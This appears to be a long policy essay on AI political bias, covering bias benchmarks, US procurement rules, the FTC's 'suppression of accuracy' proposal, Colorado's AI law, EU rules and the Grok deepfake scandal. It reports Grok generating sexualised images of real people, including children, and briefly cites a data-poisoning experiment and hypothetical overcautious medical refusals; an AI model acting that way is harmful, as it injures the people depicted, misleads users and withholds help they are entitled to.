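Rozado and Tetlock try to deal with the vaccine problem by measuring two things separately. A model's viewpoint preference is its tendency to describe some people, institutions or opinions more favourably than others, whether or not the facts justify it. Its epistemic integrity is how well it handles evidence: whether it applies the same standard to both sides, reproduces opposing arguments fairly, recalls facts correctly and makes well-calibrated forecasts. They combine the two in a formula:

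ideological bias = viewpoint preference × (1 − epistemic integrity)

A model with a viewpoint preference of 0.4 and an epistemic integrity of 0.75 has an ideological bias of 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.1. If its integrity is only 0.25, its bias is 0.3. A model with perfect integrity scores zero however much it favours one side, because it is assumed to favour that side only where the evidence supports it. The weak point is that integrity is a single composite score. A model could handle evidence well on most subjects and badly on abortion, and the average would hide it. Someone also has to decide how to weight the parts of the score.

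"Turnabout tests" measure consistency by keeping the quality of the evidence the same and reversing which political side it supports. A model might assess a study that found a gun law reduced deaths, and then an otherwise identical study that found no effect. If the model criticizes the sample as too small only in the second case, it is applying a double standard, whether or not gun laws actually reduce deaths.

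In an update on their 2026 paper, *Beyond Viewpoint Affinity*, Rozado reports on thirty models. In some tests, the models judged mathematical proofs, computer code, CVs and other largely nonpolitical material while the author's politics varied. The models favoured left-leaning people only modestly, and more capable models did so less. Other tests used politically charged material, such as news articles and data on whether a policy had worked. The left-leaning asymmetry was larger in these tests, and more capable models showed no less of it. Telling a model to ignore irrelevant political cues, or to reason more carefully, reduced the bias but did not remove it.

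These findings support the order's premise better than the questionnaires do, because a double standard about evidence is a fault under any theory of neutrality. But the update gives no figures for the effects, so it is hard to judge how much they would matter to a federal employee. Rozado and Tetlock also plan to give people the same tasks. If human officials are less consistent than the models, a biased chatbot might still be an improvement on them.

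### How OpenAI and Anthropic answered

Two large developers published their own tests between the order and OMB's memo. OpenAI's *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grader model scored the answers for five faults: stating political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any sign of political bias. The second figure is low partly because most questions people ask ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics.

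Anthropic's evaluation, *Measuring Political Bias in Claude*, followed in November and used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Anthropic counted how often a model answered both sides with similar depth, quality and willingness.

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

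Anthropic designed this test and used one of its own models as the grader, so buyers have reason not to take the ranking on trust. But Anthropic published the method and prompts, and two competitors ranked above it. The companies have since replaced the models tested.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were also among the six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested, and both scored between −1.10 and −1.18 on the Political Compass. A model can evidently lean well to the left when a questionnaire asks for its opinions and still help both sides about equally when users ask for arguments. Which result matters more to an agency depends on how it uses the model. Staff who want a summary of two positions need a model that treats both fairly, while a public chatbot that volunteers opinions on immigration would be a problem even if it wrote excellent essays for either side.

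### Buying for the government and shaping the market

The government's basic legal position is strong. No company has a right to sell it a chatbot, and an agency has to judge quality somehow. When a tax office puts a chatbot on its website, the answers go out in the government's name, so officials have good reason to care about their content. *Moody* concerned private companies' feeds, not what the government buys for itself.

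Critics reply that a developer cannot easily keep its federal product separate from the one everybody else uses. Training a leading model is very expensive, and companies sell much the same model to agencies, businesses and the public. The order adds to the problem because it covers how a model was "developed", which suggests training rather than one customer's settings. If a developer does not know which benchmark officials will use, its safest course is to train the model away from anything they might call ideological. Every user would then get the government's preferences without any law requiring it. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* accepts that chatbots have historically skewed liberal, sometimes deliberately, but warns that pressure to make them more conservative to please the administration would also undermine trust.

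This objection has a precedent in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that the government may decide what its programmes pay for, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside them. A developer could argue that a rule about training exerts that kind of control. The order's list of concepts would help the developer's case, since all five belong to one side of American politics and viewpoint discrimination is hard to justify.

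The administration can reasonably reply that Trump disclaimed any wish to regulate the private market in this order and let vendors satisfy the neutrality principle through disclosure. A company can also adjust a model for federal users with system instructions, which cost almost nothing compared with retraining. Harrison reports that users see many models as more neutral when the models are prompted to be neutral. Large customers often influence products, and few people would call it censorship when the government requires secure passwords in the software it buys. If most users prefer neutral answers, developers have a commercial reason to provide them anyway.

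System instructions are only a partial answer, because Rozado and Tetlock found that prompts reduced bias without eliminating it. An official who insisted on full compliance would in practice be asking for a differently trained model. But GSA now asks only for "reasonable efforts", and a well-documented federal configuration should usually meet that standard. This makes the final clause much easier to defend than the order.

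The clause still leaves officials discretion. They can test for "unsolicited ideological content", a term the clause does not tie to any measurable standard, and can suspend a model at any time. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Will that the clause has "less opportunity for political weaponization" than the drafts but still gives an agency some room to coerce a vendor. An agency that dropped a chatbot for inventing court cases would be making an ordinary purchasing decision. But if it dropped one for saying that Trump lost the 2020 election, and told the vendor that changing its public product would win the contract back, the case would look much more like *Vullo*.

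GSA could narrow that discretion by publishing its benchmarks, repeating each test and letting vendors contest the results. Companies might then train their models to pass the tests, but GSA could withhold some questions and still explain how it scores the answers. These safeguards would matter more if the government applied the same idea to private sales, as the Federal Trade Commission has since proposed, because a company can decline a federal contract but must follow consumer law.

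## The FTC's proposal on "suppression of accuracy" in AI

Federal purchasing rules bind only the AI companies that sell to the government. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law against deceptive business practices, proposed a policy under which hidden ideological steering could count as deceiving any customer. The FTC accused private developers of censorship for suppressing accurate answers. Several groups that commented on the proposal thought it would make the FTC the censor.

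The FTC voted 2–0 to publish a draft of its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) and took comments until 31 July. In the announcement, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he wanted to hear from businesses and consumers about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends" (FTC, 2026).

### From a slogan to a deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. For four decades the FTC has called a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decisions. The test covers AI products, and the FTC has already used it against DoNotPay, which claimed its chatbot could replace a lawyer.

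That was a specific claim about one product. The new theory starts from a general promise that the FTC attributes to the whole industry, and PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) sets out the reasoning in detail:

1. AI companies tell the public, openly or by implication, that their products aim for the best answer the technology allows.
2. Consumers believe this and rely on the answers.
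3. A company trains or instructs its model to pursue some other aim and keeps quiet about it.
4. Customers then get answers that the company has made worse on purpose, which is deception whatever the company's motive.
5. A state law that forces a company to do this conflicts with federal law, so the state law must give way.

The FTC quotes advertising as evidence that AI companies promise accuracy, including Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", xAI's "truth-seeking AI companion" and similar phrases from OpenAI. As evidence that users rely on chatbots' answers, it cites a *Forbes* column reporting that more than 90% of users do not check them.

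Bilal Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to January 2021, found both kinds of evidence thin. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), he argues that much of this language is puffery, the legal term for boasts that ordinary customers do not take literally. People who skip fact-checking evidently rely on chatbots, but they may still expect a chatbot to balance accuracy against safety, tone and the law. Sayyed wants the FTC to use surveys or similar evidence to show what consumers expect from each company.

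The FTC limits its theory to deliberate steering that customers would not expect. Its main example is a company that secretly trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* lists other motives that the FTC mentions, including public pressure over politically sensitive answers and a developer's own policy preferences. Errors caused by the technology's shortcomings, usually called hallucinations, do not count. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the FTC also accepts that a model has to balance accuracy with aims such as brevity and clarity, and that users sometimes ask for fiction.

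It is unclear whether any company does this. Sayyed notes that the FTC's main factual support is a single Fox News report about an Anthropic employee's remarks. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, compares the proposal to the FTC's failed attempt in 1978 to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children, and adds that the FTC has not identified one false advertisement or deceived consumer. Tests by Rozado and others do show that many models lean left, but a lean can come from the training data or from the people who rate answers, without the deliberate choice that the FTC's theory requires.

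According to the FTC's summary, which Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) reprints, a company can avoid liability by making clear that it puts other objectives ahead of those its customers asked for or would expect. A line in the terms of service is not enough, and the further a model departs from what people expect, the more prominent and lasting the notice must be.

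The FTC's theory at least starts from what the companies advertised, unlike the cruder version Andrew Bailey tried in Missouri a year earlier.

### Executive Order 14365 and Colorado's law

President Trump had ordered the FTC to write the statement through Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, the day his budget office issued its guidance on "woke AI". The FTC was to explain how Section 5 would override state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), Trump singled out Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI as a law that could make models "produce false results".

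That act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that never mentions race or sex still disadvantages one group. Suppose a bank's software marks down loan applicants who have moved house often, and this lowers the approval rate for one ethnic group. To avoid liability, the developer might give less weight to house moves even if they help predict missed payments. On the FTC's theory, a developer that did this without telling the bank, while advertising the software's accuracy, would be deceiving the bank.

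In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center denies that correcting bias makes a system less accurate. Whether it does depends on the correction. A hiring program that has learned from a firm's old preference for men will underrate good female candidates, and correcting that bias makes its predictions more accurate. In the loan example, the developer would give up some accuracy for a fairer result. Neither case much resembles the FTC's leading example of steering, a chatbot that rewrites history.

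xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, before the act took effect. It made six constitutional claims, mostly about free speech and equal protection, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side. It argued that Colorado violated the Equal Protection Clause by making companies prevent unintended disparate impact while exempting discrimination meant to increase "diversity" or "redress historic discrimination". Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the department's civil rights division, accused such laws of requiring companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". The exemption gives the equal-protection claim some substance, but it permitted diversity programmes and did not require anyone to run one.

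xAI's free-speech claim is awkward for the administration. The company treats the development of an AI model as expression, which is also what the FTC's critics say. If xAI won on that ground, OpenAI and Anthropic could cite the ruling against the FTC. The Justice Department's announcement mentions only equal protection.

The court has not yet ruled on the constitutional questions. StateScoop reported that on the day the department intervened, it joined xAI and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in asking the court for a pause because state legislators might soon change the law. A magistrate judge agreed on 27 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order bars Colorado from punishing violations until two weeks after the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction. PPC Land reports that the order also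 covers amended versions of the law.

Colorado then repealed the act and replaced it on 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law gives consumers certain rights and disclosures when companies use automated systems to make decisions about them. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls it narrower than the old one and says it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The FTC says in a footnote that the new law "poses many of the same concerns", because a developer might still be held responsible for discrimination that results from a customer's use of its product.

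In October the xAI suit was still pending and enforcement was still suspended, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. Weiser's office was meanwhile drafting rules for the new law and said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that such a policy does not bind future enforcement, and asked for a delay of at least twelve months.

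### Accuracy without a neutral starting point

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, whose comments pointed out that no "unaltered" model exists, accept that some AI systems can be accurate in a plain sense. For example, doctors can check a scan-reading program's results against confirmed diagnoses. The idea is harder to apply to software that judges job applications. The groups compare a general chatbot to a search engine, whose algorithm nobody can call accurate or inaccurate. The law firm ZwillGen agrees in *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) that the FTC has misunderstood how developers build these systems.

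The FTC can reasonably answer that it does not need a neutral model for comparison. If a company promised impartial product reviews and secretly trained its chatbot to favour a sponsor, it would be cheating its customers even though no perfectly impartial chatbot exists. An investigator would compare the promise with the training instructions.

That works when the promise is specific and the instructions are on file, but not for a persuasive essay or advice about a marriage, where Sayyed says many different answers are defensible. He would limit the theory to matters that anyone can verify, such as whether a model used the required sources or kept to a stated constraint. The FTC concedes in a footnote that the exact line of what counts as bias "may be difficult to draw".

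### Judging the advertisement or judging the answer

The three groups' main objection is constitutional. The FTC cannot enforce a standard of accuracy without examining what a chatbot said, so in their view it would be regulating the content of speech. They compare this to a hypothetical agency declaring that, because newspapers claim to report the truth, any paper with an undisclosed slant must change its editing or print a prominent warning. A later commission could use the same power against a chatbot's answers on climate science or vaccines.

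The groups also see viewpoint discrimination in the FTC's choice of examples. The FTC warns about "equity" and "historical injustices" but offers no conservative equivalent. The groups accept that the president's order on "woke AI" may well be lawful for the government's own purchases, but they object to applying the order's list of disfavoured ideas to private sales.

Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect. In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, published by Tech Policy Press, Kevin Moriarty similarly reads the legal analysis as covering statements about AI models, not statements by them. On that reading, the FTC could sue a company for falsely advertising that its chatbot had no political instructions, but not over a liberal answer the chatbot gave. The newspaper comparison is then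 much weaker, because a newspaper that falsely told subscribers that outside auditors checked every story could be liable without any official reading its editorials.

Keeping enforcement that narrow would be hard. To prove that a company had "distorted" its model, the FTC's lawyers would probably have to pick out particular answers and explain what was wrong with them. Sayyed also criticises the FTC for exempting some undisclosed objectives, such as cybersecurity limits, without explaining why consumers would expect those and not others. He thinks that the one-sided examples and unexplained exemptions together make it look as if the FTC wants to supervise viewpoints. He proposes applying a single rule to every undisclosed objective, whatever its politics.

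The FTC may be able to change what chatbots say without winning a case, because a developer may retrain its model just to avoid an investigation, as it might do to keep a federal contract. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF warn that the proposal's vagueness and its origin in a presidential order create the conditions for jawboning, the use of informal government pressure to influence what companies publish or suppress.

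### Overriding state law without Congress

*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that only Congress can override state AI laws, and that Congress has repeatedly failed to do so. The comments accuse the FTC of using the threat of prosecution to discourage companies from obeying laws that are still in force.

Sayyed, who is much more sympathetic to the FTC, reaches the same conclusion about its powers. Courts give little weight to an agency's opinion on preemption when it is issued without formal rulemaking. To bind the whole industry, the FTC would have to hold hearings, build a record and face judicial review.

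He also thinks the supposed conflict does not exist even under the FTC's own reasoning, because the developer of the loan software could obey both governments by adjusting it as Colorado required and telling the bank what it had done. Arnold & Porter suggests a possible answer, that a state law can obstruct a federal purpose by pushing companies into changes that are difficult to disclose fully. But difficult disclosure is still possible, and the FTC accepts that adequate disclosure can prevent deception. Sayyed would keep only the point that obeying a state law does not excuse misleading customers.

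The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also opposed the proposal, though it shares the administration's dislike of state regulation. Its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) counts more than 1,800 pending AI bills, most of them in the states. It argues that companies cannot build fifty versions of one model, so the strictest large state ends up setting the rules for everyone. R Street wants Congress to pass a national framework and the FTC to stay out of "algorithmic speech policing".

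EPIC considers the same state activity necessary. It says that AI companies broke their voluntary safety pledges, that more than 80% of state AI bills fail, and that most deal with narrow problems such as sexual deepfakes. If the FTC removed everything about ideology from the proposal but kept the attack on state laws, that would resolve much of R Street's complaint but little of EPIC's.

### The case for the proposal

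Supporters can point to a real problem. People ask chatbots about health and money but cannot see how a developer trained the model. Competition is an imperfect safeguard because customers will not leave a product over steering they cannot detect. Even Sayyed agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know when its designers' aims differed materially from what users would expect.

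The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, called the proposal "an important step" but wanted the FTC to do something rather different. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) is mostly about foreign propaganda. State media in countries such as Russia and China publish a great deal, usually without a paywall, so AI systems can easily find their articles. FDD's own research found such outlets overrepresented in American models' answers about international conflicts. FDD also cites an experiment in which researchers planted corrupted data. AI systems reached false conclusions in about half of the 450 trials and noticed the manipulation in only 6%.

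FDD asks the FTC to make companies label answers that rely heavily on material from an adversarial government, and to treat records of data sources as support for claims of accuracy. Such labels would be easier to check than a charge of ideological bias, since an auditor can trace a source without judging whether it is true. Somebody would still have to decide which outlets the labels cover. FDD's concern also falls largely outside the FTC's theory, because a developer whose model absorbed Russian propaganda by accident has not deliberately steered its answers.

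### A refused weapons question and a cautious medical answer

Safety training also steers a model away from what some users want. A developer might advertise its chatbot as an expert in the user's pocket but train it to refuse requests for instructions on making a nerve agent. According to Sayyed, the FTC exempts refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect. The exemption would cover refusing to help with an actual attack, but it may not cover every refusal, because some of the chemistry is in textbooks and lawful to publish.

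Most of the rest would not count as deceptive under the ordinary test. A user who reads "I can't help with that" knows that the chatbot has withheld something. Most people expect a chatbot to refuse such requests, and in one of the slogans that the FTC quotes, Anthropic promises safety before accuracy. A published policy on weapons would further strengthen the developer's position.

The developer would face greater legal risk if it trained the model to give a convincing but useless weapon recipe. This is hidden steering in the FTC's sense, and a false recipe is not clearly a refusal. The developer could disclose that answers about weapons may be deliberately incomplete, which would warn honest chemists and still leave an attacker unsure what to trust. The FTC seems very unlikely to sue over such a recipe, but the developer would be relying on the agency's judgment.

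Suppose a parent asks the same chatbot how much of a painkiller to give a child. The model could work out the usual dose from the child's weight, but its developer has trained it to recommend asking a pharmacist. Under the FTC's theory, it makes no difference whether the developer fears that parents will mistype the weight or fears lawsuits. The parent can see that the chatbot gave no number but may wrongly assume that it could not give one, and the FTC usually presumes that claims about health matter to consumers. The case that this is deceptive is therefore stronger than in the weapons example, though the FTC would still have to show that people do not expect this sort of caution.

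A short disclosure beside medical answers could cure the problem by explaining that the chatbot is cautious and may leave out details a doctor would give. The familiar warning that an answer is "not medical advice" does not tell the parent this. But a disclosure would not be a good remedy for a model trained to describe well-established evidence as doubtful. Its developer should have it report the evidence correctly and put the advice to see a doctor in a separate sentence.

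Read carefully, the proposal would thus allow most ordinary safety training, especially where refusals are visible and follow a published policy, but the FTC has not promised to read it that way. PPC Land points out that the draft does not distinguish routine safety training from forbidden steering, and Sayyed asks the FTC to state that safety training and refusals consistent with disclosed policies are lawful. Without that assurance, a developer cannot be sure that a policy on its website is prominent enough. Arnold & Porter warns that companies that adapt another developer's model could also be liable, even if they cannot control how it was originally trained.

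The proposal could make safety staff more reluctant to discuss their work and their models' values in public, because the FTC based its main example on a news report of what one Anthropic employee had said about fairness. Developers could also respond by explaining their training more fully, which would be good for users, or by no longer advertising accuracy.

### The proposal's status and the FTC's safety inquiry

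The Federal Register still listed the statement as proposed at the end of August 2026, and by early December there was no public sign of a final version. Finalising it would not create new legal duties. The FTC can already bring a deception case under Section 5, and it would have to prove that case in court, where judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

The FTC has since used its consumer-protection powers against two of the same companies, reportedly over safety and privacy rather than censorship or political slant. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies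 had received similar demands, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said that the inquiry could be costly and lead to changes in how it designs its models.

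## Foreign speech rules, American AI companies and visa bans

The FTC's proposal on accuracy challenged American states as well as AI companies. Jim Jordan's House Judiciary Committee and the State Department have accused foreign governments of censorship, chiefly the European Union and Britain. In December 2024, Jordan's staff urged the US government to stop working with foreign bodies on AI rules that would restrict Americans' lawful speech. By the end of 2025, Jordan had subpoenaed OpenAI, and the State Department was checking visa applicants for past work in content moderation.

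### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), passed in 2022, governs online services that carry other people's content. The largest platforms and search engines must regularly assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, and take steps to reduce them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and models as products, whether or not anyone posts their output online, and sets stricter duties for more dangerous uses. A chatbot built into a social network can fall under both laws.

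People disagree about how much the DSA affects lawful speech. Natali Helberger, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, says in *Is the EU really censoring Americans, interfering in elections* (Thomas, 2026) that censorship of political speech is exactly what the law is meant to prevent. Jordan's staff point out that the law directs platforms to consider information "which is not illegal" when they assess risks. The DSA does not order anyone to delete lawful posts, but a company that must reduce a risk to "civic discourse" or face a large fine may find that hiding such posts is the easiest way to do so.

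### The February 2026 report on Europe

On 3 February 2026 the House Judiciary Committee's staff published *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II*, based largely on documents subpoenaed from technology companies. It argues that the European Commission spent a decade pressing platforms to change their rules, and that this censored Americans because most large platforms apply one set of rules worldwide. Separate rules for each country would be expensive and would require platforms to track where their users are. Users could also evade them with a VPN, software that disguises a user's location.

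The best evidence comes from an internal TikTok document, in which staff gave compliance with the DSA as the "primary motivation" for a round of changes to the company's worldwide rules that began in 2023. The new rules covered "media presented out of context", which can include true statements. Critics had objected to CISA's use of "malinformation" for much the same reason. The committee's staff also found that YouTube removed an American documentary on vaccines after the Commission had asked platforms about it in writing.

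In August 2024, hours before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X, the EU's internal market commissioner, Thierry Breton, wrote to Musk that the Commission would not hesitate to make full use of its "toolbox" under the DSA. The First Amendment does not bind European officials, but an American regulator who sent such a letter would have trouble defending it under *Vullo*. The Commission distanced itself from the letter, and Breton resigned soon afterwards.

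The House Judiciary Committee's *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026) is less convincing when it calls the €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on X in December 2025 "obvious retaliation" for protecting free speech. According to IT-Online, the Commission fined X for deceptive design, a lack of transparency about advertising and giving researchers too little data. X could have fixed all of these without removing any posts. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the law, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

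### What the documents show about AI

Some of the subpoenaed documents concern AI. In June 2023 Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission, asked companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code on disinformation whether they wanted a new group on generative AI. A Google employee emailed colleagues that they didn't "really have a choice" about joining. That email is better evidence of pressure behind a voluntary scheme than anything the committee's staff had produced about NIST's guidance. The group met at least three times in late 2023 and early 2024.

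In March 2024 the European Commission sent TikTok a formal request for its internal guidelines on AI-generated content, writing that such content might harm "human dignity". TikTok answered that it planned automated "large scale moderation" of AI content and would demote anything "potentially misleading". In election guidelines published the next month, the Commission asked platforms to reduce the reach of AI-generated misinformation. The guidelines were formally voluntary, but Prabhat Agarwal, who heads enforcement of the Digital Services Act, had told platforms that any measures they used instead must be "equal or better".

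The committee staff's concern about satire is reasonable. A satirical video made with AI is as much a person's expression as a cartoon, and an automated system searching for "potentially misleading" content may not recognise it as satire. But the request to TikTok and the election guidelines dealt with what people post on social networks. Neither is evidence that European officials told OpenAI or Google which questions a chatbot should refuse.

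The Commission rejected the report the day it came out, according to AFP's *EU rejects 'nonsense' censorship charge from Trump allies* (2026). Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the allegations "pure nonsense" and cited figures from Meta, which made 24.5 million moderation decisions in the EU in the first half of 2025 and reversed almost 30% of them. Regnier credited the DSA for the reversals and added that the Commission was investigating Meta for possibly hiding political content. A right of appeal protects users, but it does not address the charge that officials influenced the rules themselves.

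Claes de Vreese, also of the University of Amsterdam, told Thomas that platforms choose to apply European rules elsewhere and could offer different services in different places. He also said the meetings were not secret, since the Dutch regulator had published one of them online. NetChoice's *House Judiciary Exposes Global Censorship Threat* gives the industry's view that the fines are too heavy for companies to resist. As with federal contracts, an AI developer can easily give a chatbot different system instructions in France and in Ohio, but retraining the model to satisfy EU regulators would change it for everyone.

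### Subpoenas to OpenAI and xAI

In March 2025 Jordan had only asked OpenAI for records concerning the Biden administration. On 5 November he subpoenaed its communications with foreign governments about content moderation. He reasoned that ChatGPT counted as a "very large online platform" under the DSA, according to MLex's *US House Judiciary Chair Jordan subpoenas OpenAI's communications to foreign governments* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) adds that he was concerned about British and Brazilian rules.

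On 16 March 2026 Jordan wrote to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Reddit, Rumble, TikTok and xAI. According to the House Judiciary Committee, he reminded them that the subpoenas were "continuing in nature", so they had to keep and hand over new messages to and from foreign officials as well as old ones. Jordan had not sent xAI one of his AI letters a year earlier, but xAI had since bought X, which was already under subpoena.

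Jordan was reacting to press reports that Agarwal's staff had moved from email to an encrypted app and that many had set their messages to delete automatically. In his letter to Apple, published by the House Judiciary Committee (2026), he accused the Commission of trying to hide its censorship from the public. If the reports are right, European journalists and courts would also find it harder to learn what officials had asked of companies. But the officials had some reason to fear exposure, because the State Department had restricted Breton's travel three months earlier.

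The subpoenas could affect safety work that has little to do with Facebook posts. An AI company might have to give Congress its messages with a foreign government about which requests its model should refuse. That could discourage frank discussion of nerve agents, for example, without protecting anyone's political speech.

### Grok and the sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress that person, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made three million sexualised images of women and children in a few days, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis (2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

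Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X, and the European Commission followed two weeks later.

| | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 12 January 2026 | 26 January 2026 |
| Law | Online Safety Act 2023 | Digital Services Act |
| Main question | Whether X protected people in Britain from illegal content | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features |
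| Largest possible fine | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | 6% of worldwide revenue |

The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) also raises the question of whether X should have sent the Commission a risk report before launching the features. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) traces the duties to Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which require platforms to assess and reduce risks. Vergnolle examined three years of X's risk reports and found that none treated Grok as a risk. In one, X classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

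Musk accused Grok's critics of looking for an "excuse for censorship", according to Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*. The State Department warned Britain that the United States could retaliate against a ban on X, according to *Trump Officials Rush To Defend Musk Against UK Sanctions* (2026), from the left-leaning site National Memo. Ofcom had anticipated the charge of censorship. In its announcement, reprinted in nen.press' *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, it denied being a censor and said it does not tell platforms which posts or accounts to remove.

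The case is hard for people who regard foreign safety rules as censorship, because objecting to a fake nude picture of a classmate doesn't require a theory of misinformation. The picture shows an identifiable person who did not agree to it, and the politics of the person requesting it are irrelevant, as they are for a nerve-agent recipe. American law is at least as strict on this point. The First Amendment does not protect sexual abuse images of real children, and in 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI fakes, without the consent of the people shown.

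The American warning makes more sense as an objection to the penalty. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site. Blocking X to stop unlawful pictures would also block a great deal of lawful political speech. A British court could order this only if it was appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm, and an order limited to Grok's image tools would be much easier to defend.

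Vergnolle argues that if the Commission cannot enforce the DSA in the Grok case, where the illegality is least in doubt, it will struggle with disinformation and other contested material. Opponents of the DSA could accept her reasoning and oppose enforcement because of it. The same two articles of the DSA cover abusive images and harm to "civic discourse", so winning the case would strengthen the powers that Jordan's staff fear. The Commission could reduce that worry by basing any decision only on the illegal images.

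Ofcom has since narrowed its inquiry. In February it said the investigation would not include xAI because the Online Safety Act limits its power over illegal images made by standalone chatbots, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026). The investigation might therefore not cover a picture made on Grok's own website and never posted on X. Ofcom also planned an audit in which its researchers would use X and Grok through their own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). In October, after X had fixed a fault in its age checks, Ofcom set aside the questions about protecting children from pornography but kept those about illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open on 14 October, and the Commission had not announced a decision on Grok by early December.

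xAI announced limits on image generation in January, but in June *Wired* still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). In a filing for its stock market listing, SpaceX, xAI's parent company, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect at the start of December. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best answer when regulators have not yet enforced the existing ones.

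### Visa measures against moderators and campaigners

On 2 December 2025 the State Department sent all American missions a cable about applicants for the H-1B visa for skilled foreign workers. The department told consular officers to check the CVs or LinkedIn profiles of applicants, and of relatives travelling with them, for work in areas including misinformation, content moderation, fact-checking, compliance and online safety, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. The policy applied to all visa applicants, but the department wanted H-1B applicants reviewed more closely because so many of them work in technology, according to the LexisNexis copy of the report.

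NPR also obtained the cable. Michigan Public's *State Department to deny visas to fact checkers and others, citing 'censorship'* (2025), which carries NPR's story, describes the cable as an instruction to reject people who had done such work. Under the narrower wording that both outlets quote, officers should seek a refusal if they find evidence that someone was "responsible for, or complicit in" suppressing, or trying to suppress, speech that American law protects. A job in content moderation leads to scrutiny but does not by itself justify a refusal.

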